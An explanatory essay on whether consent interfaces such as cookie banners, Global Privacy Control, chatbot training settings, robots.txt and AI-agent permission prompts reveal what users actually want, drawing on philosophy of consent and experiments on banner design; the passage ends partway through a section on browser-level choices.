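# Whether consent interfaces tell AI systems what users want

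## What are consent interfaces, and which AI systems receive their signals?

A consent interface is any screen, setting or file through which a person or a website can permit or refuse a use of data or content. The best-known kind is the cookie banner. Others include the privacy switch in a web browser, the account setting that decides whether a chatbot's developer may train on a user's conversations, and the text file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to stay out. Another is the prompt that appears before an AI agent (an assistant that also acts in other programs) sends an email or buys something. Each interface produces a signal, which is a recorded output, such as a click, a browser header or a line in a file, that another system can read. How much that system can learn from a signal about what the person wants depends a good deal on which interface produced it.

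### Five signals in one day

Suppose Ruth, who lives in California, visits a newspaper's website, and a banner asks her to accept cookies or manage them. Cookies are small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, and advertising companies use them to recognise the same visitor on different sites. Ruth's choice applies to the newspaper and to the advertising and analytics companies whose code runs on its page, and all of them should follow it. Many publishers use a consent management platform, a company whose software shows the banner and stores the choice in a cookie, in the browser's local storage or behind an interface designed by the advertising industry. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for California's privacy regulator, describes two weaknesses in this arrangement. The choice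 has no standard storage location, so the publisher has to assume that every third party knows where to find it. Web pages also load piece by piece, so an advertiser's code may start running before the banner software has a choice to report.

Ruth has also switched on Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that succeeds an earlier, failed signal called Do Not Track. Her browser now sends an extra line, `Sec-GPC: 1`, with every request for a page, image or script. The newspaper receives it, as do the advertising companies whose material the page loads. *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines the line as a request not to sell her personal information, share it with third parties or use it to target advertisements across sites. In California, a business that detects the signal must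 by law treat it as a valid opt-out. According to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a public review of the draft, at least five US states require businesses to honour GPC, and California will require every browser to offer the setting from January 1, 2027.

The header has only one valid value, 1, and under the draft a server must disregard any other. A browser with GPC off sends no header, so a website can't distinguish a visitor who is happy to have her data sold from one who has never heard of the setting.

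Ruth has a free ChatGPT account and has never opened the menu that holds the training setting, which controls whether a developer may train its models on a user's chats. ChatGPT labels it "Improve the model for everyone", and signed-in users can find it under Settings and then Data controls. It is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The signal is the position of this switch, and OpenAI receives it. If Ruth turns the switch off, OpenAI should leave her new conversations out of training. But if she later gives a reply a thumbs up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation around it. Voice mode and the coding agent Codex have separate controls.

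Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a similar switch. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning it off keeps new and previously stored chats out of future training but doesn't remove them from models that Anthropic has already trained or begun to train. Anthropic may still train its internal safety models on chats that its safety classifiers flag.

In the afternoon Ruth updates her portfolio website. In its top-level folder is a file named robots.txt, in which she has written three lines:

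```
# Please do not train on these photographs
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The line that begins with a hash sign is a comment, which crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, skip. The next line names the crawler she is addressing, and the last disallows every path on the site. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for AI training, and OpenAI treats a block on it as an indication that the site's content should not be used to train its foundation models. The convention dates from 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the current standard. A crawler looks for a group of rules under its own name. If it finds none, it follows the group addressed to all crawlers, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. Ruth's file therefore applies to no company other than OpenAI. To refuse Anthropic's training crawler as well, she would have to add two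 lines for ClaudeBot and repeat the file on every subdomain, as Anthropic instructs site owners.

In the evening she lets ChatGPT use her email account and tells it to send the client a reminder. Before it acts, a card may appear with the name of the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, she may be able to deny the action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions through the same account, or, for some accounts, always allow. ChatGPT should then send the email or drop it. Actions such as sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings and making purchases can require extra review, and ChatGPT may refuse some of them without showing a card. App permissions are separate from the training setting, so approving the email neither allows nor forbids OpenAI to train on the conversation that produced it.

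### Opt-in, opt-out and defaults

In each of these cases, the default is what happens if Ruth does nothing. An opt-in rule prohibits the use of her data until she permits it, while an opt-out rule allows it until she refuses. The two rules can offer her the same options and still lead to different results if she does nothing.

OpenAI applies both. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but not on data from businesses or API customers unless they opt in. If Ruth typed the same letter into a client's business account, her inaction would have the opposite effect. A company can also change its rule. Claude was opt-in until 2025, when Anthropic revised its privacy policy to allow training on users' chats unless they disabled the setting, as Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model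 for personal data usage*. Users who left the setting alone went from being excluded from training to being included, even if their wishes hadn't changed.

Laws make the same choice. According to Zimmeck and colleagues, some laws require a person's consent before tracking, others give people a right to opt out, and a third approach prohibits certain uses of data regardless of what users choose. They built GPC for the opt-out laws because nobody can realistically send a separate refusal to every site. The United States is an opt-out regime, as Zimmeck (2026) notes in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, so people remain opted in unless they signal otherwise.

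Under robots.txt, a crawler may access a site unless a rule forbids it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this default is wrong for creative work, because copyright is opt-in by nature and requires anyone using a work to get permission first. An opt-out system leaves creators to find and refuse every AI developer, including those that don't exist yet. Developers would presumably reply that asking the owner of every web page for permission is no more practical than asking every site to refuse every crawler. Both approaches take a lot of work, and the default determines whether developers or creators have to do it.

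Permission prompts are instead opt-in for one action at a time, since the assistant waits when the card appears. If Ruth chooses "Always allow", the assistant can proceed without asking from then on, and she has to find a setting if she wants to stop it.

### Training and live answers

Ruth's robots.txt file refuses training but leaves live retrieval open. Training means that a developer uses a page's text or images to shape a model, usually months before anybody uses that model. Live retrieval happens after a user asks something, when the assistant opens current web pages and uses them to write its answer. A program that opens a page for this reason is a user-triggered fetcher. Search crawlers fall between the two, indexing pages in advance so that the assistant can find them later.

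The companies give these programs separate names, and a site owner has to refuse each one by name. The table combines Search Engine Journal's comparison of three companies' schemes with the companies' own descriptions.

| Company | Training | Search index | Live question | Does robots.txt bind the live fetcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" |
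| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

If Ruth blocks only GPTBot, ChatGPT can still open her portfolio for someone who wants to hire a photographer. She may be happy with that. Many site owners want visitors but don't want to supply training data, which is why OpenAI keeps the settings independent of each other.

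The last column reflects a disagreement about whose wishes count. OpenAI makes the exception because a user started the visit, and on that view the fetcher is more like a browser than a crawler. Anthropic lets the site's owner refuse even when a user started the visit. If Ruth asks an assistant about a rival's website and the rival's file disallows the visit, the assistant can satisfy only one of them.

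A refusal also affects live fetchers and training crawlers differently. If Ruth blocks a live fetcher that obeys robots.txt, her pages drop out of answers from then on. If she blocks a training crawler, she affects only what it would have collected later; Anthropic describes a block on ClaudeBot as covering a site's "future materials". Hutiri and colleagues add that permission to train is all or nothing, since the owner of a work can't control afterwards where, for how long or for what purpose people use the model. They think consent at the moment of use could carry conditions, so that a musician, for instance, could allow some uses of a song and forbid others.

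Newer formats may make refusal simpler, but they don't settle what counts as training. In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt signal against AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google the signal will also cover grounding, the use of current web content to support the answers of its Gemini models. A site owner who uses the signal would therefore refuse Google more than the word "training" suggests.

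### Which of these signals reach AI systems

Cookie banners and GPC mostly address advertising systems, and neither was designed to communicate a choice about AI. Ruth's browser sends its GPC header to ChatGPT's website as it does to every other, but the header is a request about selling data, sharing it with third parties and targeting advertisements across sites. A developer that trains its own model on what she typed into its own chatbot is not obviously doing any of those things. Evidence about banners and GPC therefore applies to AI by comparison. The comparison is fair where the problem is the same, such as when refusing takes more clicks than accepting or a software company has set a switch in advance. It is weaker for the consequences of a mistake, because an advertising company can stop using a cookie, while a trained model keeps what it has already learned.

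The other three interfaces send signals directly to AI developers and assistants. The training setting and robots.txt govern which data models are trained on, and robots.txt also governs some of what assistants may read when they answer. Of the five interfaces, only the permission prompt lets an assistant check with the person it is working for during a task.

### Four ways a signal can fail

A signal passes from a person through an interface, and perhaps an intermediary, to a recipient, and it can fail at any of those points.

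Ruth may have no settled preference. She has never considered whether her chats should train a model, and her switch is on because that is OpenAI's default. OpenAI would receive the same signal from someone who had thought about it and was glad to help.

The interface can also shape the answer. The newspaper's banner put acceptance one click away and refusal behind a second screen, a design known as obstruction. If Ruth accepts because she wants to read the article, the platform records her consent, but the permission she gave may differ from what she would prefer.

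Sometimes someone other than the user sets the signal. A browser company can ship its product with an opt-out signal already on. Zimmeck acknowledges the worry that this could be the vendor's choice and not the consumer's, but argues that choosing a browser for its privacy is itself a choice. A parent may control the training setting on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account. Ruth's robots.txt protects only her own site. When a client publishes her photographs, the client or its web host writes the robots.txt, and Hutiri and colleagues point out that rights holders often have no say in that file.

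Finally, the recipient may ignore an accurate signal. Opt-out signals such as GPC "merely express a preference upon which the recipient must act", as Zimmeck writes, and nothing in the browser enforces them. Robots.txt also doesn't enforce its rules. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can read Ruth's three lines and copy the photographs anyway.

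Each failure needs its own remedy. Even if a law made every company obey consent signals, Ruth's training switch still wouldn't show what she wants, because she never touched it. A well-designed switch, in turn, wouldn't stop a crawler from ignoring robots.txt.

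## When does a choice on a screen reveal a preference?

Ruth's click on the newspaper's banner looks like better evidence than her untouched training switch, since it shows that somebody acted. But an advertising company may not be able to conclude much about her wishes from it, because what people permit doesn't always match what they want.

### Permitting and wanting

Consent means permitting something that would otherwise be off limits, while a preference is what a person would rather have happen, whether or not she has said so. A patient who dreads an operation may still sign the form, giving her surgeon full permission to do something she badly wants to avoid. Ruth's click is a milder case, since she would rather read the article without advertisers tracking her.

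The patient's choice shows that she prefers the operation to living with her illness, and Ruth's shows that she prefers the article with tracking to a search through the second screen. A choice shows how a person ranks the options she is offered, and nothing about other options. No surgeon can offer the patient a cure without the operation, but the newspaper's publisher could have put "reject" next to "accept" and decided not to. If an advertising company concludes from Ruth's click that she likes personalised advertisements, it is partly mistaking the publisher's decision for her preference.

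The opposite case is a photographer who would be delighted for a model to learn from her pictures but has never told anyone. Whether she has consented depends on what consent is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the attitudinal view, consent is a state of mind, and words or gestures are only evidence of it. On the performative view, there is no consent until the person communicates it. (The labels come from *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016), a post about the philosopher Tom Dougherty on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.) Dougherty takes the performative view and compares consent to a promise, which no one can make without telling the person it is made to. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen reply that this is true of promises but not of consent, which they hold to be just the attitude.

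Suppose a landowner has decided that her neighbour may cut across her field but hasn't told him, and he crosses. On the attitudinal view, he had permission without knowing it and did her no wrong, though one can still blame him for taking the chance. On the performative view, he trespassed. The practical argument for the performative view is that consent changes what other people may do, so they need some way to tell when it has been given. Defenders of the attitudinal view reply that the field is hers, so whether he wronged her should depend on her will and not on what he had heard. The philosopher Victor Tadros, as Dougherty describes his position, takes a middle view in which a person who consents must try to communicate, but nobody has to receive or understand the attempt.

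Suppose a user switches on a training setting, but a fault stops the change from reaching the server. She has consented on the attitudinal view, and also on Tadros's, because she tried to communicate her consent. She hasn't consented if consent requires the recipient to understand her. If the setting is on by default and she never opens the menu, she hasn't tried to communicate anything, and if she has never heard of the setting, she can hardly have an attitude to it either. So an untouched default is not consent by itself under any of these theories, unless continuing to use the service after reading a notice is a way of saying yes. The dispute matters less for what she wants, because a click is at most evidence of a preference, whether it is consent or only evidence of consent.

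### When consent is valid

A person can also click "accept" without giving valid consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, sets out the usual conditions: she must be competent to decide for herself, act voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising. Competence is mostly in question for children and for adults whose judgement is impaired by illness. Voluntariness and understanding cause more problems online.

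Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that staying away from websites may cut people off from so much of their social and commercial life that it is unclear how freely they consent. She also describes a "transparency paradox" that makes it hard for people to understand what they are agreeing to. Hardly anyone will read a full explanation of a company's data flows, but a short summary leaves out the details that would matter to the decision, such as who the company's business partners are and what they have promised.

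Most people think patients' consent to surgery is good, even though patients rarely grasp the details of an operation either. Nissenbaum argues that this consent depends on trust rather than on the form. Patients sign because they trust years of medical training, state and board certification, professional codes and a system with some interest in their recovery. Websites have no comparable system behind them, so each agreement has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". That seems right about surgery, and it explains why a clearer banner might not help much. But Solove (2013) notes in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that overriding people's choices for their own good denies them a choice even more directly.

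Whether consent is valid is also a separate question from whether it reveals a preference. The patient's consent is valid, but it doesn't show that she likes operations. Someone else might accept cookies without reading the notice, though he would have agreed if he had read it. His consent is poor, but his click happens to reflect his preference accurately.

### Whether there is a preference to reveal

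Ruth may not have a definite view about tracking for her click to show or hide. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of psychological research on choice, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences in the act of answering. He compares these preferences to the pitches in an old story about a baseball umpire, who says they are nothing until he calls them.

Some of Slovic's evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When gamblers had to choose, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put the higher price on the long shot, and so did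 87% of those who had just chosen the safe bet. That last group preferred the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when pricing. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit this result but still found preference reversals. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Cookie banners give web users plenty of repetition but almost no feedback, since nobody can trace an unwanted advertisement to a particular click.

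Slovic doesn't claim that every preference works this way. His examples are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People who drink coffee every morning presumably don't construct that preference afresh each time. Choosing whether to let a company train a model on one's conversations seems much closer to Slovic's examples. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. In experiments that Simon (2008) reports, people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A consent platform that stores a click for months may be recording a preference the user no longer has.

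### What shoppers would pay for privacy

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, ran a similar test on privacy with real money. Over three weekend days, research assistants recruited 349 women outside two women's clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh to take a short survey. In return, shoppers could have an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 gift card that let the researchers link each purchase to the shopper's name. The researchers varied only how they presented the two cards.

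| How the shopper met the choice | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Saw both on one sheet, anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Saw both on one sheet, identified card first | 26.7% |
| Received the identified card, could swap | 9.7% |

Every shopper chose between the same two cards, and swapping meant dropping one in a bin and taking another from a bin within arm's reach. Standard economic theory predicts the same result in all four rows. The gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the middle rows, where only the order differed, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

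Shoppers in the top row were in effect deciding whether to sell their purchase records for $2, and those in the bottom row were deciding whether to pay $2 to keep theirs private. Acquisti and colleagues estimate an average selling price of $1.04 and an average buying price of $0.19, a ratio of 5.47, compared with an average of 2.92 for ordinary goods. The ratio is rough because they assume that everyone who ended up with the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing.

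Because the cards were assigned at random, the two groups should have had similar mixes of opinions. At least 42% of the women would therefore have ended up with whichever card they were given. If nobody reacted against the card she was holding, about 10% wanted anonymity regardless of which card they started with, and about 48% wanted the money regardless. More than half of these shoppers thus behaved as if they had a privacy preference, at least at a price of $2, so it is too strong to conclude that people have none. A large minority behaved as if the default had decided for them. A researcher who saw only a shopper's final card could not tell whether it reflected a preference or the default.

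### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for people telling pollsters that they value privacy highly and then giving their data away for very little. In a German experiment, shoppers could buy DVDs from either of two nearly identical online stores. One was a euro cheaper but required a date of birth and monthly income, while the other required a year of birth and a favourite colour. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all chose the cheaper store. Some commentators conclude that behaviour shows what people really want and that lawmakers should worry less.

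Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, argues that survey answers and purchases can't contradict each other, because a survey answer expresses a general attitude and a purchase is a judgement about one risk in one setting. A shopper may care a lot about privacy and also think that a store bound by European data law is unlikely to do much harm by knowing her income. Someone might sell his address to a retailer for a dollar and refuse to sell it to a stalker at any price. Solove also cites a study of social media profiles in which men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's, which fits a difference in risk better than a difference in how much men and women value privacy.

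This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it makes clicks weaker evidence of what people prefer. Solove warns against generalising even from one situation to a nearly identical one at a different time, because people make these decisions in a snap. On his account, we can't conclude from Ruth's click on one newspaper's banner what she would choose on the next newspaper's, let alone whether she would like a chatbot to learn from her letters.

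It also matters why people decide so quickly. They may be tempted by an immediate reward when the harm is far off, or they may not know what will happen to their data. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 357 Americans and Starbucks vouchers. Participants could have $7 if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a website, or $5 if they didn't. They could decide at once or wait a week for details of the website, and all the vouchers arrived on the same later date. Waiting cost one group a dollar, and deciding at once cost another group a dollar. Participants who feared temptation should pay to lock in the private voucher, while those unsure of the risk should pay to wait.

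Seventeen of 118 people paid to wait, and 12 of 120 paid to lock in privacy. The share who waited rose from 22% when both options were free to 61% when deciding early cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives these choices. His evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between 17 and 12 is small and people may have waited only to save the dollar. When both options were free, 78% decided immediately, before they knew anything about the website. Cofone guesses that some of them wanted to get it over with, as some people do when they close a cookie banner.

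### Preferences about where data goes

If general attitudes predict particular choices badly, one remedy is to describe preferences more exactly, as Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) first set out the theory in full. It holds that people expect information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what conditions it may move. Patients accept that a doctor will share their records with a specialist but would be appalled if she sold them to a marketing company.

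On this view, "does Ruth want to share her data?" has no answer until somebody says which data, with whom and for what. She may be happy for a chatbot's developer to read a conversation to fix a fault but unhappy for it to train a model on the same conversation, and a single switch can't record both. In a survey by Martin, 1,915 people rated 77,480 short scenarios about mobile phones, roughly 40 each, and the results supported the claim that expectations of privacy depend on the social context. Those scenarios were imagined, though, and Acquisti's study of shoppers suggests that people may choose differently when money is involved.

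Contextual integrity works best where the norms are old. For a new technology, somebody has to pick the established setting it most resembles, as Nissenbaum did when she compared search engines to public libraries. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that this step leaves too much room for argument and that in court the better-funded party, usually the company, will tend to win it. Anyone guessing at users' wishes faces the same difficulty. A conversation with a chatbot might resemble a library search, a diary or a visit to the doctor, and the norms of those settings differ enormously. Context is a good guide to what users want done with their medical records but a poor guide for chats, so a developer still needs some signal from the user.

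### How much a recipient can learn from a choice

A choice is informative to the extent that willing and unwilling people choose differently. If both groups press "accept" at the same rate, the recipient learns nothing about whether any user is willing, however many press it. To put a number on this, we can assume that each user is either willing or unwilling. This assumption is generous, because the gift card evidence suggests that some users may have no preference for an interface to recover.

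The likelihood ratio compares the two groups' rates for one answer:

```
likelihood ratio of "accept" = P(accept | willing) / P(accept | unwilling)

odds that an accepter is willing = odds before the click × likelihood ratio
```

P(accept | willing) is the share of willing people who accept. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the recipient learns.

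Mutual information covers all the answers at once. It is the average reduction in the recipient's uncertainty about willingness (W) when it receives the signal (S). The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

```
I(W; S) = H(W) − H(W | S)

H(W) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),   where p is the share who are willing
```

H(W) is the uncertainty before the signal, and H(W | S) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. The difference between them is zero for a useless signal and H(W) for a perfect one.

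Take an invented service with 1,000 users, of whom 400 are willing to let it use their data and 600 are not. The uncertainty at the start is 0.97 bits, so no interface can yield more than that. The table shows three designs, with made-up rates. (How far real banners move people is a question for experiments.)

| Design | Willing who accept | Unwilling who accept | Total accepting | Share of accepters who are willing | Likelihood ratio | Mutual information |
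|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal buttons | 360 of 400 (90%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 480 | 75% | 4.5 | 0.38 bits |
| Refusal behind an extra screen | 380 of 400 (95%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 800 | 47.5% | 1.36 | 0.08 bits |
| Setting on by default | 396 of 400 (99%) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 936 | 42% | 1.1 | 0.03 bits |

When the default raises the number of accepters from 480 to 936, the company can report more consent but knows less about which accepters are willing. Under the default, 42% of those who keep it are willing, compared with 40% of all users, so the company could have identified willing users nearly as well without looking at the switch.

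A refusal is much more informative than silence. With the setting on by default, 64 people switch it off, and 60 of them are unwilling. When someone switches it off, the company should lower its estimate that she is willing from 40% to about 6%, a gain of 0.44 bits. When someone leaves it alone, the estimate rises from 40% to 42%, a gain of less than 0.002 bits. Refusals are more informative because they take effort that few willing people would make. Under the other designs, at least 90% of refusers are also unwilling (480 of 520 with equal buttons and 180 of 200 with the extra screen). The designs differ mainly in how many of the 600 unwilling people manage to refuse. People who find the switch may be unusually confident with menus or unusually worried, so a company shouldn't assume that the 60 are typical of the other unwilling people.

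The company also can't use its total to work out how many users are willing, because it knows that 936 users stayed but not how often willing and unwilling users leave the setting alone. If 93% of unwilling users do so instead of 90%, a service with only 100 willing users would produce the same total. If half of unwilling users do so, it would take about 890 willing users.

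## How much of a cookie-banner choice is preference and how much is design?

The acceptance rates for the service with 1,000 users were invented, but researchers have measured real ones by showing people different cookie banners at random. Most of this work came after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the position, choices and wording of a German website's banner in three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. According to Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, about 72% of those visitors accepted when "accept" and "decline" looked alike, and 79% did when "accept" stood out. One of the German banners offered no way to refuse, so it couldn't show what happens when refusing is possible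 but takes more work.

Two small experiments tested whether the design of a consent pop-up affects what people choose. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) used a browser extension to show 40 people in the US different pop-ups on the sites they visited, and found that moving "decline" to a second screen cut refusals from 45% to 23%. Grassl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in a similar test with 228 people in the UK.

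### A week of randomised banners

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) also tested banners in people's own browsers, but with many more participants. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a paid-study website, and offered them $7.50 to use a Chrome extension for about a week. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, from Facebook and Amazon to sites few would have known, and then browsed as usual. When they reached a new site, the extension could show a random one of six consent banners in place of any banner the site already had. If the site had its own consent form, the extension tried to enter the participant's choice there, so the choice often had real consequences. The final sample was 563 people, who made nearly 23,700 choices.

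The baseline banner had buttons for settings, "accept all" and "reject all", which refused only non-essential cookies. Two banners used obstruction, leaving either "reject all" or "accept all" off the main screen so participants had to open the settings to find it. The other three changed only the order or colour of the buttons. Every banner had an X in the corner for closing it without choosing.

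The top row of the table gives the percentage of baseline banners that ended each way, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Banner | Assigned sites: accept | Reject | Close | Own browsing: accept | Reject | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 24% | 8% | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | +8.3 | −17.8 | +3.9 | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden | −46.4 | +19.3 | +23.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
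| "Accept" listed first | +2.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" first, others grey | +3.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" listed first | +0.3 | +1.4 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding "reject" cut refusals by about three-quarters on the assigned sites and two-thirds during ordinary browsing. Hiding "accept" cut acceptances by about 70% in both settings. Colour and order changed choices by about four points at most, and many of those differences could be due to chance.

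The two hidden-button rows also give a rough estimate of how much of the choice is preference. On the assigned sites, about 19% of banners ended in acceptance even when "accept" was a click further away, and about 6% ended in refusal even when "reject" was. Banners were assigned at random, so in roughly a quarter of cases people wanted one of those two answers enough to look for it. The figure for ordinary browsing is 23%. In most of the remaining cases, people either took whichever button was in reach or closed the banner. Some of them surely had a mild preference. Opening the settings added about four seconds, and a person can sincerely prefer not to be tracked and still not think refusing is worth four seconds on a site she will visit once.

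Website owners seem to know that design affects what users choose. A later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) cites Utz and colleagues' finding that 57.4% of major EU sites used at least one manipulative element, and Nouwens and colleagues' figure of more than 80% for the 10,000 most popular UK sites.

The 2025 version of the paper also reports that 30.8% of participants varied their choices across websites when the design stayed the same, and 68.9% did when it changed. Part of this rise may come from counting more banners. An average participant saw about 42 banners, of which about seven would have been the baseline. Someone who departs from her usual answer on one site in 20, whatever the banner looks like, has a 30% chance of doing so at least once in seven banners and an 88% chance in 42. If the 30.8% comes from baseline banners alone, the larger number of banners could explain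 much of the rise. The 2026 version keeps only the 68.9%, and the changes in the table are better evidence of the effect of design.

### Signs of a steady preference

The same experiment produced good evidence that people weren't just clicking at random. Participants closed far more banners during ordinary browsing than on the assigned sites, and a survey at the end asked them what they thought closing a banner did. When Farronato and colleagues counted each closed banner as the answer the participant believed they were giving, the results for the two phases were nearly the same. About 63% intended to accept on the assigned sites and 62% during ordinary browsing, and 30% intended to refuse in both.

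Willingness to accept also varied more than five times as much between participants as between websites. Some people nearly always accept and others nearly always refuse, and a banner's design only partly hides this difference.

The website still made some difference, in ways that fit Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on context. People were about 3 percentage points more likely to accept on sites they had heard of, and about 7 points more likely on sites they normally visited. They were less likely to accept on adult, political and government websites than on shopping sites.

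But people can also answer consistently out of habit. When Bielova and colleagues asked French participants why they had accepted cookies, half said it was out of habit. Among American participants who accepted, 38.6% said they trusted the website, 21.9% said accepting was easier, and 17.6% wanted the site to work properly. Trusting a site is at least close to being content with how it uses data, but the other two reasons are about getting on with the visit. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, asked whether the 61–65% acceptance rate reflects a fear of losing convenience more than any benefit people see in accepting. The German experiments give this idea some support, since 48% of users there believed that declining would block or break the website.

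People opened the settings and chose particular cookies on only 3% of baseline banners. Of those people, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, and 7% allowed cookies for selecting and delivering advertisements. They are unlikely to be typical, so the 7% may not hold for everyone. But "accept all" bundles cookies that store a language setting with cookies that track a visitor between sites, and someone who wants only the language cookie will often find it easier to accept both.

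### Closing the banner

Closing the banner was the second most common response during ordinary browsing, after accepting. In the final survey, 52.2% of participants believed that closing it meant refusing cookies, and 21.7% that it meant accepting them. Most US websites collect data unless someone tells them to stop, so in effect they treat closing the banner as acceptance. The extension therefore changed nothing on the site when a participant pressed the X.

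European regulators also disagree about what closing a banner means. France and Luxembourg interpret it as refusal, and Italy and Sweden as indecision. If Ruth closes the same banner in three cities, the publisher may have to treat it as a refusal in Paris and as no answer in Rome, and can treat it as permission in San Francisco.

This matters most on sensitive websites. According to slides that Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) presented in February, people who avoided accepting on adult, political and government sites tended to close the banner instead of clicking "reject all". Given what most participants believed, many of them probably thought they had refused. On an American site, they would usually have left tracking on where they wanted it least.

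### Why a browser-level choice came out ahead

To compare policies they couldn't test directly, Farronato and colleagues built a model of how people choose. Each option has a value to the user, called its utility, and she is more likely to pick an option the higher its utility is compared with the others:

```
P(option) = exp(u(option)) / sum of exp(u) over all the options

u(accept all) = v
u(reject all) = 0
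u(close)      = b × v + k

For anything that requires opening the settings, subtract c.
```

Here v is how much the user values accepting compared with refusing, b is the probability she gives to the idea that closing means accepting, and c is the cost of the extra click. The term k covers whatever else makes closing attractive or unattractive, and it rose during the week as participants grew readier to close banners. The user can also choose some cookies and not others, which always requires the settings. (The full model has small extra terms for order and colour.)

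Farronato and colleagues estimated these values for three types of user:

| Type | Share of users | Value of accepting (v) | Cost of a click (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptors | 45% | 2.66 | 2.90 |
| Discerners, who mildly prefer accepting | 37% | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Rejectors | 18% | −4.96 | 2.65 |

Acceptors and discerners, who together make up 82% of users, care more about avoiding one extra click than about whether they accept or refuse cookies. Rejectors are the only group that cares more about the choice itself.

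Even rejectors often fail to send a refusal. Suppose one of them believes closing a banner refuses cookies, so b is zero. By the seventh day k is about 0.5, and the formula gives a 37% chance that she clicks "reject all" on the baseline banner and a 61% chance that she closes it. If "reject all" is hidden, those chances become 4% and 92%. A site that hides the button and treats closing as permission would therefore nearly always track her, with no refusal on record.

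Farronato and colleagues then estimated how well off users would be under different rules. They converted utility into dollars by putting a value on users' time, using the four extra seconds it takes to open the settings, the roughly 53 sites participants visited each week, and an hourly wage based on each participant's household income. The table gives dollars per user per week. Only differences between figures in the same column are meaningful, because the model has no natural zero.

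| Rule | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing means accepting (typical in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| All options visible, closing means refusing (EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and users know what closing does | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
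| Browser accepts everywhere | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
| Browser refuses everywhere | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
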